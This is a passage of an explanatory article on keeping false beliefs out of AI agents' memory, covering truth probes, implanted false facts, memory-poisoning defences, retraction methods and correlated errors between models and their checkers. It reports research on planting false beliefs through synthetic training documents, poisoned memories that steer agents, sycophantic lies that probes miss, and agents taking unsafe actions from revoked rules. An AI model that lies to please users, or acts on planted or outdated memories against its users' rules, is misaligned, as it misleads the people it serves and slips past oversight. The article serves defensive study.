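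Probes detected truth less reliably when the model had to work something out. Probes trained on single facts worked on two facts joined by "and", but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained directly on those counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. For the coding assistant, this suggests trusting a probe more on "pg_dump is PostgreSQL's backup tool" than on "three of the shop's five services use PostgreSQL".

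*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with its user. A probe trained on all the kinds, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. So the model has a direction in its activations that covers them all, but finding it required examples of sycophantic lies.

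### Readings that flip during a conversation

The wording around a statement also affects which direction in the model's activations best separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. A probe in a running agent therefore has to be trained on text in the format the agent will receive.

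An agent's context also grows, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this can reverse a probe's readings. They told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe then classified false answers as factual. It may only have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day examples.

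The improved probe also flipped when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Its readings reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The model's answers followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The readings also went back and forth with each change of speaker in a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. CCS usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation.

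Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role without changing its underlying knowledge. Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The conversations shifted the readings somewhat less in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and very little in a 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers tried only a few conversations, most of them deliberately extreme, so it isn't known whether weeks of work on a supposed PostgreSQL project would have a similar effect. To test for it, designers would need control statements with known answers about the shop itself, because the readings for general facts hardly moved.

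### Reading confidence from inside

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is directly relevant to calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model with prompts that asked only for answers and never mentioned confidence. A single direction in the model's activations still correlated at 0.80 with how often it got each question right over repeated attempts.

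*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared such a probe with stated confidence in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. The probe combined activations from across the model's written reasoning, because any single position holds only a compressed version of what came before. Its expected calibration error was much lower than that of the model's stated confidence. Probes also sharply reduced the error in two other models without changing the models.

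When Sarfati and colleagues cut off a larger forecasting model's reasoning and forced an immediate answer, the answer and its confidence were mostly the same as after full reasoning. This fits the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured with the Martingale Score. It also means a system could record the model's initial answer and confidence before the model generates reasoning to support them.

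*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a way to train a model to state better-calibrated confidence, so that checking its confidence no longer requires access to its activations. A probe reads the model's activations just before it answers and scores a large set of its responses. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, then train the model on the corrected responses. The method worked on factual questions with short answers, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate.

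Neither the probe nor the retrained model detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently. This is a serious gap for an agent's memory, because an assistant that wrongly guesses "PostgreSQL" in every session makes the kind of error that such a probe misses.

Signals that need no access to activations can be calibrated about as well as probes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two probes had calibration errors of 0.141 and 0.125, while a measure based on the frequency of the model's answers had an error of 0.130. Recalibration reduced the probes' errors to 0.072 and 0.039, but it also improved most of the other signals. A probe's advantage depends on what it is compared with, and stated confidence is often a weak baseline.

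### Following an agent through a long run

All of these tests use single statements or answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) argues that beliefs are harder to track in agents because a mistaken view may form gradually over many steps and every run has a different history of actions and results. Most of the evidence from agents is about whether activations predict that a run will fail, which is an easier question.

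*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes of a model's internal activations can predict early on whether a run will fail. In a text-based crafting game, the probes did this after a single round with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In a simulated web shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

Scores like these can be misleading if some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempts ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk gets an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses only each task's difficulty and no information from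 the individual runs.

They therefore compared only successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. For two open-weight models on programming tasks, probes that read activations within the first ten turns had average scores of 0.513 and 0.509, barely better than chance. For one of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out a true score of about 0.55 or more. The activations did reveal almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on, and the project alone is a good indicator of difficulty. In simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when a monitor's score reached between 0.84 and 0.93.

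This doesn't refute *Doomed from the Start*, which used different tasks and small models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker models' failures are easier to predict from their behaviour, and that the signal gets stronger later in a run. But anyone who builds a probe for an agent's notes should take the same precaution and test whether it can separate true from false notes on the same subject. Otherwise, the probe may score well only because it has learned that notes about databases are usually right and notes about customers are usually wrong.

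### Traces of a claim's source

If activations showed which source a belief depended on, they could fill gaps in a provenance record. The closest evidence comes from Sarfati and colleagues, whose forecasting model read news articles before answering. They removed one article at a time and reran the model. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to reflect it. Across all removals, the size of the forecast change had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, but 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations. The probe also predicted the direction of the forecast change in 84% of cases.

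The written reasoning revealed the influence of planted evidence much more reliably, concealing it only 2.9% of the time when Sarfati and colleagues inserted fabricated articles. Reading the reasoning may therefore be enough to spot a dramatic false report, while a probe is more useful when the influence comes from ordinary background material.

Taint tracking could use this kind of measurement. Ouyang and Hou's derivation graph needs a weight for how much each source influenced a new entry, and the language model that estimated those weights was its weak point. A system could instead remove a web page, run the step again and measure how much the activations change. That would require an extra run for every source, and nobody has shown that it works for an agent's memory. If two pages made the same false claim, removing either one alone might change nothing, so both would appear harmless.

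Activations seem less helpful for distinguishing text a model wrote from text falsely attributed to it. Lampinen and colleagues replayed most of their conversations from scripts that other models had written, formatted as though Gemma had produced the replies. When Gemma wrote its own replies in one of the conversations, the probe's readings shifted in much the same way. They tested only for factuality, so some other direction might still separate Gemma's replies from scripted ones. But a truth probe would do little to detect that someone had forged the assistant's side of an earlier session.

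### Beliefs implanted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs to see whether those beliefs could be told apart from ordinary ones. Their most successful method used a language model to generate tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true. They then trained the target model on these documents. One model trained this way held that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, they also stated false facts in the prompt as convincingly as possible.

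The first test used a standard truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. For most of the false facts, it classified the false version as true and the correct version as false, whether the model had learned the fact from documents or only read it in the prompt. The main exceptions were obviously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. So a standard probe may mark a claim as true only because the agent has just read a persuasive page.

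A second probe had the advantage of training on implanted falsehoods labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. It caught most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted with documents, it missed every invented event from after the end of the model's original training data, and three of five invented events from before. One invented claim about a later event was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. Plausible falsehoods like these are also the most likely to get past other checks.

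Detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that such a probe responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and that the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The test also doesn't identify a claim's source. Implanted facts appeared on both the true and the false side of the probe's training data, so the probe learned to separate true claims from false ones, rather than claims the model had read from claims it had learned. A probe for provenance would need labels for where the model got each claim and equal shares of true and false claims from each source.

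Questioning the model separated the two kinds of belief more clearly than the standard probe did. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on false information and should answer from common sense. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, but those trained on documents mostly kept it, and letting one of them reason for longer made almost no difference. The test works best when the model has prior knowledge that contradicts the claim. The assistant has no such knowledge of the shop's database, so it has little to check the note against when someone challenges it.

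### What a model represents and what is true

The main objection to truth probes is that they can at best detect what the model represents as true. If the shop has moved to MySQL but everything the model has seen indicates that it uses PostgreSQL, a perfect probe will classify "the shop uses PostgreSQL" as true. A probe may not even detect what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that the direction they found might represent what is commonly believed or easy to verify. Adding a probe on a second model does not solve the problem, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that probes' errors correlate across models at least as strongly as the errors in the models' answers.

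Defenders of probes can reply that a gap between what a model says and what it represents is worth finding even when nobody knows the truth. The results on misleading prompts, stated confidence and removed articles all show such gaps. Agents produce them in practice too. Yang and colleagues' agents often wrote down the correct value in their reasoning and then reported a tool's wrong one. A system can compare the assistant's statement with the probe's reading whenever it saves a note:

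| The assistant writes | The probe indicates | The shop uses | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | MySQL | MySQL | The mismatch exposes an error |
| PostgreSQL | MySQL | PostgreSQL | False alarm |
| PostgreSQL | PostgreSQL | MySQL | The error passes |

How often the first row occurs depends on why the assistant is wrong. If it repeats a false tool output while its activations still represent the correct answer, comparing its words with its activations has a fair chance of catching the error. If it is agreeing with a developer who insists on PostgreSQL just to please them, a probe trained without examples of sycophancy will probably miss the error. After a long session built around the wrong database, the probe's readings may have shifted along with the assistant's answers, as they did in the conversation about chakras. If the false claim comes from an out-of-date configuration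 file that gave no sign of being unreliable, the assistant's words and activations will agree.

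## What happens to a suspect claim, and how well do the defences work?

A missing source, a low trust ceiling or a probe result that conflicts with the assistant's words can make a claim suspect. The system then has five main options, shown here for the web page's claim that the shop has moved to MySQL.

| Response | What the system does | If the shop has moved | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
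| Admit | Replaces the PostgreSQL note | No cost | The assistant rewrites working code |
| Admit with lower confidence | Stores MySQL at, say, 14%, beside PostgreSQL | New code probably still targets PostgreSQL | Little cost, if the model heeds the 14% |
| Hold | Keeps the claim apart until the assistant has read the configuration file | A short delay | One unnecessary check |
| Reject | Discards the claim | The assistant keeps writing code for the wrong database | No cost |
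| Retract later | Admits the claim, then withdraws it and everything derived from it if the evidence turns | No cost | Whatever damage happens before the retraction |

The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose the page has raised the probability of MySQL to 14%, a needless rewrite would waste ten hours, and missing a real move would waste five. Admitting the claim wastes an expected 0.86 × 10 = 8.6 hours, and rejecting it wastes an expected 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. Reading the configuration file takes a minute, so the assistant should hold the claim and check the file. If no file or server can settle the question, holding the claim only postpones the decision.

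EquiMem, a memory for groups of agents that debate with each other, can admit a suspect claim but give it less weight. The system, described in *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026), gives a proposed entry a higher score the less it would crowd out other entries and reshuffle the results of other agents' searches. Each entry that passes gets a weight in proportion to its score, and a low weight reduces its influence on later searches. The system deletes nothing, so new evidence can still raise the weight. Meng and colleagues report that EquiMem beat other safeguards in every set-up they tried. Because the score measures how much an entry disturbs the memory, a false entry that causes little disturbance can pass. The pass mark is the running median of recently accepted scores. Taken literally, this mark can never fall, because every accepted entry scores at or above it, so a long-running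 memory could become steadily harder to add to.

A system can also reject part of a claim. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a memory system that checks each note against the conversation it came from. If a note fails this check, the system splits it into single facts and keeps, corrects or discards each one, because throwing out the whole note might lose valid information.

*AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends that customers reject or flag poorly supported output before it enters memory, and mark outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them. If an agent turns out to have made something up, it recommends rechecking everything that agent wrote in the session and alerting the other agents. This is a vendor's advice and comes without test results.

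### False claims refused and true claims lost

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested the decision to admit a claim to shared memory. In each scenario, six agents share a belief store for six rounds and receive invented source material, some of it false. When an agent proposes a claim, an admission policy admits it, requests more evidence, keeps it private to that agent or abstains. Another copy of the same model, called the consumer, then answers a question using only the store. The team ran 100 scenarios with each of four models.

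When the store held one false belief and no competing true one, the consumer asserted the false belief in 97% to 99% of 553 probes, depending on the model. It declined to answer whenever the policy had admitted nothing. The consumer had no source other than the store, so the result shows how fully a model relies on memory when it has no alternative. A model with a search tool might do better.

When a true belief stood beside the false one, the consumer gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 probes (15%) and named both values in another 46, so the falsehood appeared in about 44% of answers. That rate ranged from 60% for Qwen3.5-9B to 16% for Claude Opus 5. With three or more false beliefs beside a single true one, the share of purely false answers rose again to 42%. All these probes came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source confirmed the truth two rounds later. Still,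 the results are a reason to keep rival claims visible instead of letting one overwrite the other.

The policies differed in how they decided:

- The majority vote admitted a claim if a cited source supported it and nothing visible contradicted it.
- The model judge asked a language model to decide.
- The source-type gate admitted recent, uncontradicted claims from sources labelled authoritative.
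- The independence vote required two supporting sources, after merging near-identical texts.

Each cell below gives the percentage of false claims refused, followed by the percentage of true claims lost.

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 / 4 | 35 / 54 | 89 / 90 | 33 / 47 |
| Model judge | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 68 / 68 | 53 / 57 |
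| Source-type gate | 84 / 52 | 86 / 54 | 86 / 87 | 88 / 65 |
| Independence vote | 69 / 87 | 74 / 88 | 88 / 95 | 75 / 89 |

A policy that refused claims at random would have two equal numbers in each cell. By that standard, the model judge could not tell true claims from false ones, even with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The independence vote was worse than random with every model. Only the source-type gate was clearly better than random, except with Llama.

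The share of true claims lost overstates the loss of knowledge, because agents often repeated claims that were already in the store. The consumer's answers show the practical effect better. With the source-type gate, the consumer gave false answers in 6% to 9% of probes and correct answers in 58% to 65% of the scenarios that contained a true value. With the independence vote, it gave false answers in 11% to 18% and correct answers in 13% to 17%.

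The gate's advantage depends on accurate labels. When one agent received a false claim and a reworded copy of it, the gate kept the claim out as long as the copy was labelled as an ordinary web page. When the copy was labelled as an official register, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 70% of cases.

Li and colleagues also tested the independence vote with perfect information about which sources had copied which others, which no real system has. The vote then rejected every copy, true or false. But it admitted 95% of false claims that had a separately worded second source, and 90% of true ones. Detecting copies stops an agent from counting one source twice, but two sources that didn't copy each other can still both be wrong.

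### Comparing a memory with its neighbours

A-MemGuard checks entries when the agent retrieves them, because a planted memory may look harmless until a particular request makes it relevant. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe the check as follows:

1. The system retrieves several memories related to the request, four in most of the tests.
2. The model reasons from each memory separately to an action.
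3. The system gives each line of reasoning a score for how far it departs from the others.
4. It drops any memory whose score is above a threshold and saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson".
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the saved lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

A-MemGuard's headline result, a cut of more than 95% in attack success, applies to an early stage of the attack. On an agent that handles health records, attacks succeeded at the retrieval stage 100% of the time without the defence and about 2% or less with it. Between 6% and 36% of attacks still changed the agent's final result, depending on the model and search method, compared with 100% without the defence. On general-knowledge questions, the attacks' final success rate fell less, in one set-up from 48% to 43%. With the defence, accuracy on harmless tasks changed by between −12 and +1 percentage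 points for health records and between −5 and +14 for general questions.

The method assumes that bad memories are a small minority. In one set-up, comparing eight memories instead of two cut the final attack success rate from 42% to 4%. But agents often have only one memory on a subject. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, used an adapted version of A-MemGuard that has to skip the consensus check when there is only one record.

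Li and colleagues tried the consistency check as an admission policy in their benchmark. It refused only 18% of false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other three models, because the false claims came with supporting source text. With Claude Opus 5, it withheld about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones. The result shows that agreement with the available text is a weak test of truth, but it doesn't contradict the original experiments, because Li and colleagues tested only this component, in a role it wasn't designed for.

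The coding assistant could have a worse version of this problem. If it has written four notes that all assume PostgreSQL, and then saves a fifth that correctly reports the move to MySQL, the correct note is the outlier, so A-MemGuard would drop it and might store the reasoning behind it as a lesson in what to avoid.

### Repeated checks and the cost of false alarms

Adding more checks can make a defence worse. Saad's Cognitive Immune System checks claims between the steps of a model's reasoning, to stop a made-up claim before later steps build on it. A small language model compares claims with Wikipedia, and a graph records which claims led to which. Saad inserted false statements into HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and tested a sample of 200. The full system detected 12% of the false statements and wrongly flagged 7% of true ones. A version that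 used only the Wikipedia check detected 22% and raised no false alarms. Saad attributes the low detection mainly to the model rewording the inserted claims before the checker reached them.

Saad also proves a bound on the number of checkpoints needed. If each checkpoint detects a false claim with probability *d*, the claim passes one checkpoint with probability 1 − *d* and passes *k* independent checkpoints with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. To bring this down to a target escape rate *e*, the system needs

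*k* = ln(*e*) / ln(1 − *d*),

rounded up. With *d* = 0.12 and *e* = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.128 = 23.4, so 24 checkpoints would let no more than 5% of false claims escape.

The bound leaves out false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. A true claim passes one checkpoint with probability 0.93 and passes all 24 with probability 0.93²⁴ = 0.175. The system would therefore flag 82% of true claims at least once. Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false:

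| Checkpoints | False claims flagged (of 100) | True claims flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63 | 16% |
| 6 | 54 | 318 | 14% |
| 12 | 78 | 523 | 13% |
| 24 | 95 | 742 | 11% |

After 24 checkpoints, a flagged claim is hardly more likely to be false than a claim picked at random. Requiring three flags before the system acts would reduce the share of true claims affected from 82% to 23%, but the system would then catch only 56% of the false ones.

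The Wikipedia-only version needs only 13 checkpoints for the same target. Its test produced no false alarms, but the real rate may still be above zero. Even if 200 true claims had all passed, the rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, and 13 checkpoints would then flag 18% of true claims. Wikipedia also has no article on the shop's database.

These calculations treat Saad's figures as the rates for a single checkpoint. If the figures describe a whole chain, each checkpoint is weaker and the system would need more of them. The calculations also assume that checkpoints err independently, but a checker that misses a claim once will often miss it again.

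The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged claim. If it rejects every flagged claim, 24 checkpoints would destroy most of the agent's knowledge. If a flag only makes the assistant reread a configuration file, the assistant has to do 742 short checks, though most claims have no such file. A fixed rule can also block true information without flagging it, as Singh's trust ceilings did with true corrections.

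### Retracting a belief and what depends on it

Some false claims will get past any admission check, so the system also needs a way to retract them. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate project from A-MemGuard, suggests that much of the benefit comes from managing memories after admission. Its method attaches verification results to each memory and uses them throughout the memory's life to give it less weight, merge it or retire it. On four benchmarks of web and programming tasks, the method outperformed the best rival memory system in all 16 comparisons, and filtering memories only once at the start accounted for only part of the gain.

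Researchers worked on retraction long before language models existed. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores the justifications for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A justification can also depend on the absence of something. The coding assistant's store might contain:

- The shop uses PostgreSQL, because the configuration file names it and nothing indicates a move.
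- The backup script should call pg_dump, because the shop uses PostgreSQL.
- The database needs a nightly backup, because the assistant's PostgreSQL guide recommends it, and separately because company policy requires it.

If a new configuration file names MySQL, the system marks the first belief as out. The advice about pg_dump loses its only justification and is marked out too, while the nightly backup stays in because of the company policy. The system keeps the retracted entries, so if the new file turns out to belong to a test project, it can restore them without redoing the work. It also does not allow two beliefs to support only each other, since such a pair could survive after all the outside evidence was gone.

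A more abstract theory came from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985, and people call it AGM after their initials. It describes how an ideally rational agent should change a set of beliefs *K*. Expansion, written *K* + *p*, adds a claim *p*. Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, gives up *p* while keeping as much as possible of the rest. Revision adds *p* while keeping the set consistent, and it combines the other two:

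*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

To accept that the shop doesn't use PostgreSQL, the assistant first gives up the belief that it does, then adds the new claim. If there are several ways to restore consistency, it gives up the beliefs it considers least important, which the theory calls the least entrenched.

AGM assumes that the agent has already decided to accept the new claim, so it can't replace an admission check. It also doesn't record reasons. "The backup script should call pg_dump" doesn't logically contradict "the shop uses MySQL", so AGM allows the assistant to keep the advice after dropping the note that justified it. A truth maintenance system would remove the advice too. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), AGM provides a foundation for updating agents' beliefs but is hard to apply when those beliefs may be in stored notes, retrieved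 text, summaries and the model's own parameters. For example, deleting a note doesn't remove the same belief from the parameters.

### Rolling back after a failure

Recent systems apply the older idea of recorded justifications to agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that recovery has to cover every known descendant of a bad record, because summaries and rules based on it can remain active after the record is removed. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a method for this. It starts from a failed run and a list of faulty memories, which it assumes something else has already identified.

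The method follows recorded links from each faulty memory to the claims, plans, tool calls and new memories that depended on it. It keeps any of these that an unaffected source also supports, deletes the faulty memories, and sets aside unsupported memories that still carry a faulty detail. Finally, it reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a case as recovered if the new answer was correct. They then asked the last question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory, to see whether the failure came back. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of cases that were repaired and stayed repaired.

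| Method | Recovered | Failure came back, among recovered cases | Repaired and stayed repaired | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, but rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

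Dependency-guided rollback was best at correcting the immediate answer, but repairs planned by a language model lasted in more cases. Rerunning nearly every step worked best of all but took about four times as many model calls. Most of the failures that returned involved outdated memories. Among recovered cases of that type, 78.1% failed again. The PostgreSQL note would be one such memory. In another 50 cases, adapted from a different benchmark and all containing planted false memories, rollback recovered 68.0%, and the failure returned in only 5.9% of those.

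The experiment barely tested the retraction of derived beliefs. Of 143 memories that might have needed it, 141 had other support according to the method's rules, and the system set none aside. Those rules are lenient. They keep an entry if one unaffected source supports any part of it. For example, a plan that specifies a destination and a budget would survive if a good source backed only the destination. The rules also treat a memory as good evidence if nobody has yet identified it as bad.

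### Revoked claims that agents still obey

Many memory systems keep an outdated claim and mark it as invalid, which preserves a history for audits. The mark is useful only if something acts on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined five memory systems using nine scenarios and nine models. In each scenario, the memory held a revoked rule that allowed a harmful action and a current rule that forbade it. One revoked rule let a single reviewer approve new software. The agent asked the memory an ordinary question and then chose what to do.

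Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off returned the revoked rule with its mark in place. Both ranked the revoked rule above its replacement every time, perhaps because the old rules were worded more absolutely. The agents received only the text of the two rules, without the marks, and took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
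|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds revoked records | 0% |

The instruction did little because nothing indicated which rule was outdated. More capable models were no safer as a group. The rate was 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast, 33.3% for GPT-5.5 and 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory can still influence the answer even when the model recognises the newer fact.

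A filter on marks also fails if the system never creates them. When the researchers stated each change in plain text instead of entering the mark themselves, mem0, LangMem and cognee recorded none of the nine revocations. Graphiti recorded four. Zep recorded six but didn't expose the marks to the agent's software, which therefore couldn't filter on them.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also checks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. Without marks, it reduced unsafe actions on mem0 to zero, but in one of the two mem0 set-ups it also withheld 6 of 24 current facts. On Zep, where no ordinary filter is possible, it helped only slightly, with 315 unsafe actions in 810 trials compared with 364 without it. An early version of the guard treated results higher in the list as newer. On a memory that gave no dates, it withheld the current rule, kept the revoked one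 and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

Checking provenance would not have helped in any of these scenarios, because the revoked rule came from the organisation itself and would have passed. Nothing checked whether the rule still applied when the agent read it.

### A separate authority over actions

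If a false belief gets through admission and nobody retracts it, the surrounding system can still stop the actions that follow from it. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement. The inhabitants could believe anything, but a separate authority compared every attempted action with the actual state of the world and refused the impossible ones.

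The researchers told all five inhabitants about a load of ore that had never existed. The three groups of runs differed only in how the inhabitants treated the source.

| Treatment of the source | Was the claim admitted? | Futile actions per run | Actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | 837–961 | 0 |
| Not checked | Yes | 884–992 | 0 |
| Distrusted | No | 0 | 0 |

The authority refused all 5,455 actions based on the false claim, so it never changed the official record. But the inhabitants who believed the claim stayed wrong for the whole simulated week and wasted about 900 actions per run.

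The waste was so large partly because the inhabitants were fixed programs that didn't take refusals into account when making decisions. In another test, they tried about 41 times per run to use a resource that someone else had reserved, while a group run by a language model stopped after one to three attempts. The distrustful inhabitants also had an easy test, because their source sent them nothing except the one lie. If it had sent true reports as well, they would have rejected those too.

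In another experiment in the same settlement, false beliefs misled a tribunal that had to judge who had sabotaged the mine. When physical traces were unreadable but the tribunal could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, it blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases and left the other 42 unresolved. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 unresolved. When Marsden and colleagues added a truthful eyewitness, access to beliefs led to more correct verdicts in 9 of 11 simulated worlds. Ignoring doubtful beliefs was better only when they contained no first-hand evidence.

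For the coding assistant, the live database server is a natural authority of this kind. If the assistant wrongly believes that the shop has moved to MySQL, it will fail to connect with a MySQL driver, whatever its notes contain. But the server checks only the commands it receives, so it can't stop the assistant from emailing a supplier that the shop no longer needs PostgreSQL support.

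## How often do models and their checkers make the same mistakes?

A designer might have a second language model review claims that no server checks, such as those in the assistant's emails, before the assistant sends them. The review helps only if the second model errs on different claims. If the assistant wrongly writes that the shop has moved to MySQL and the second model makes the same mistake, the email goes out with the false claim. A shared error is a mistake that the agent and its checker both make on the same claim.

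### An older lesson from software

Engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which separate people write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each result. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six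 never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have coincided only about 126 times.

Some programmers had made the same subtle mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that programs could also fail together because of quite different faults. Critics had blamed the students' working methods, but the reply cites a NASA-led project with 20 programs that also found that failures were not independent.

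According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

### The same wrong answer

Two models can both be wrong but give different answers. If the shop uses PostgreSQL, but the assistant writes "MySQL" and the checker believes it is MongoDB, their disagreement can still alert the system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

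One study compared models' published answers on two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

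The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% overlap for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, so using a checker from another company removes only a small part of the overlap.

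Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose the three wrong options attract 75%, 15% and 10% of mistaken answers. Two models that chose independently in these proportions would agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of the time. The 60% agreement on Helm therefore doesn't prove that models copy each other or share a hidden flaw. It still makes a checker less useful, because the checker will often accept the same plausible wrong answers that the agent gives.

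Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA. It covers all questions, including those the models get right, and subtracts the agreement to expect from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would give the same answer 65.3% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3) if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

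Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy, as in the Helm data. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so figures for current models may differ.

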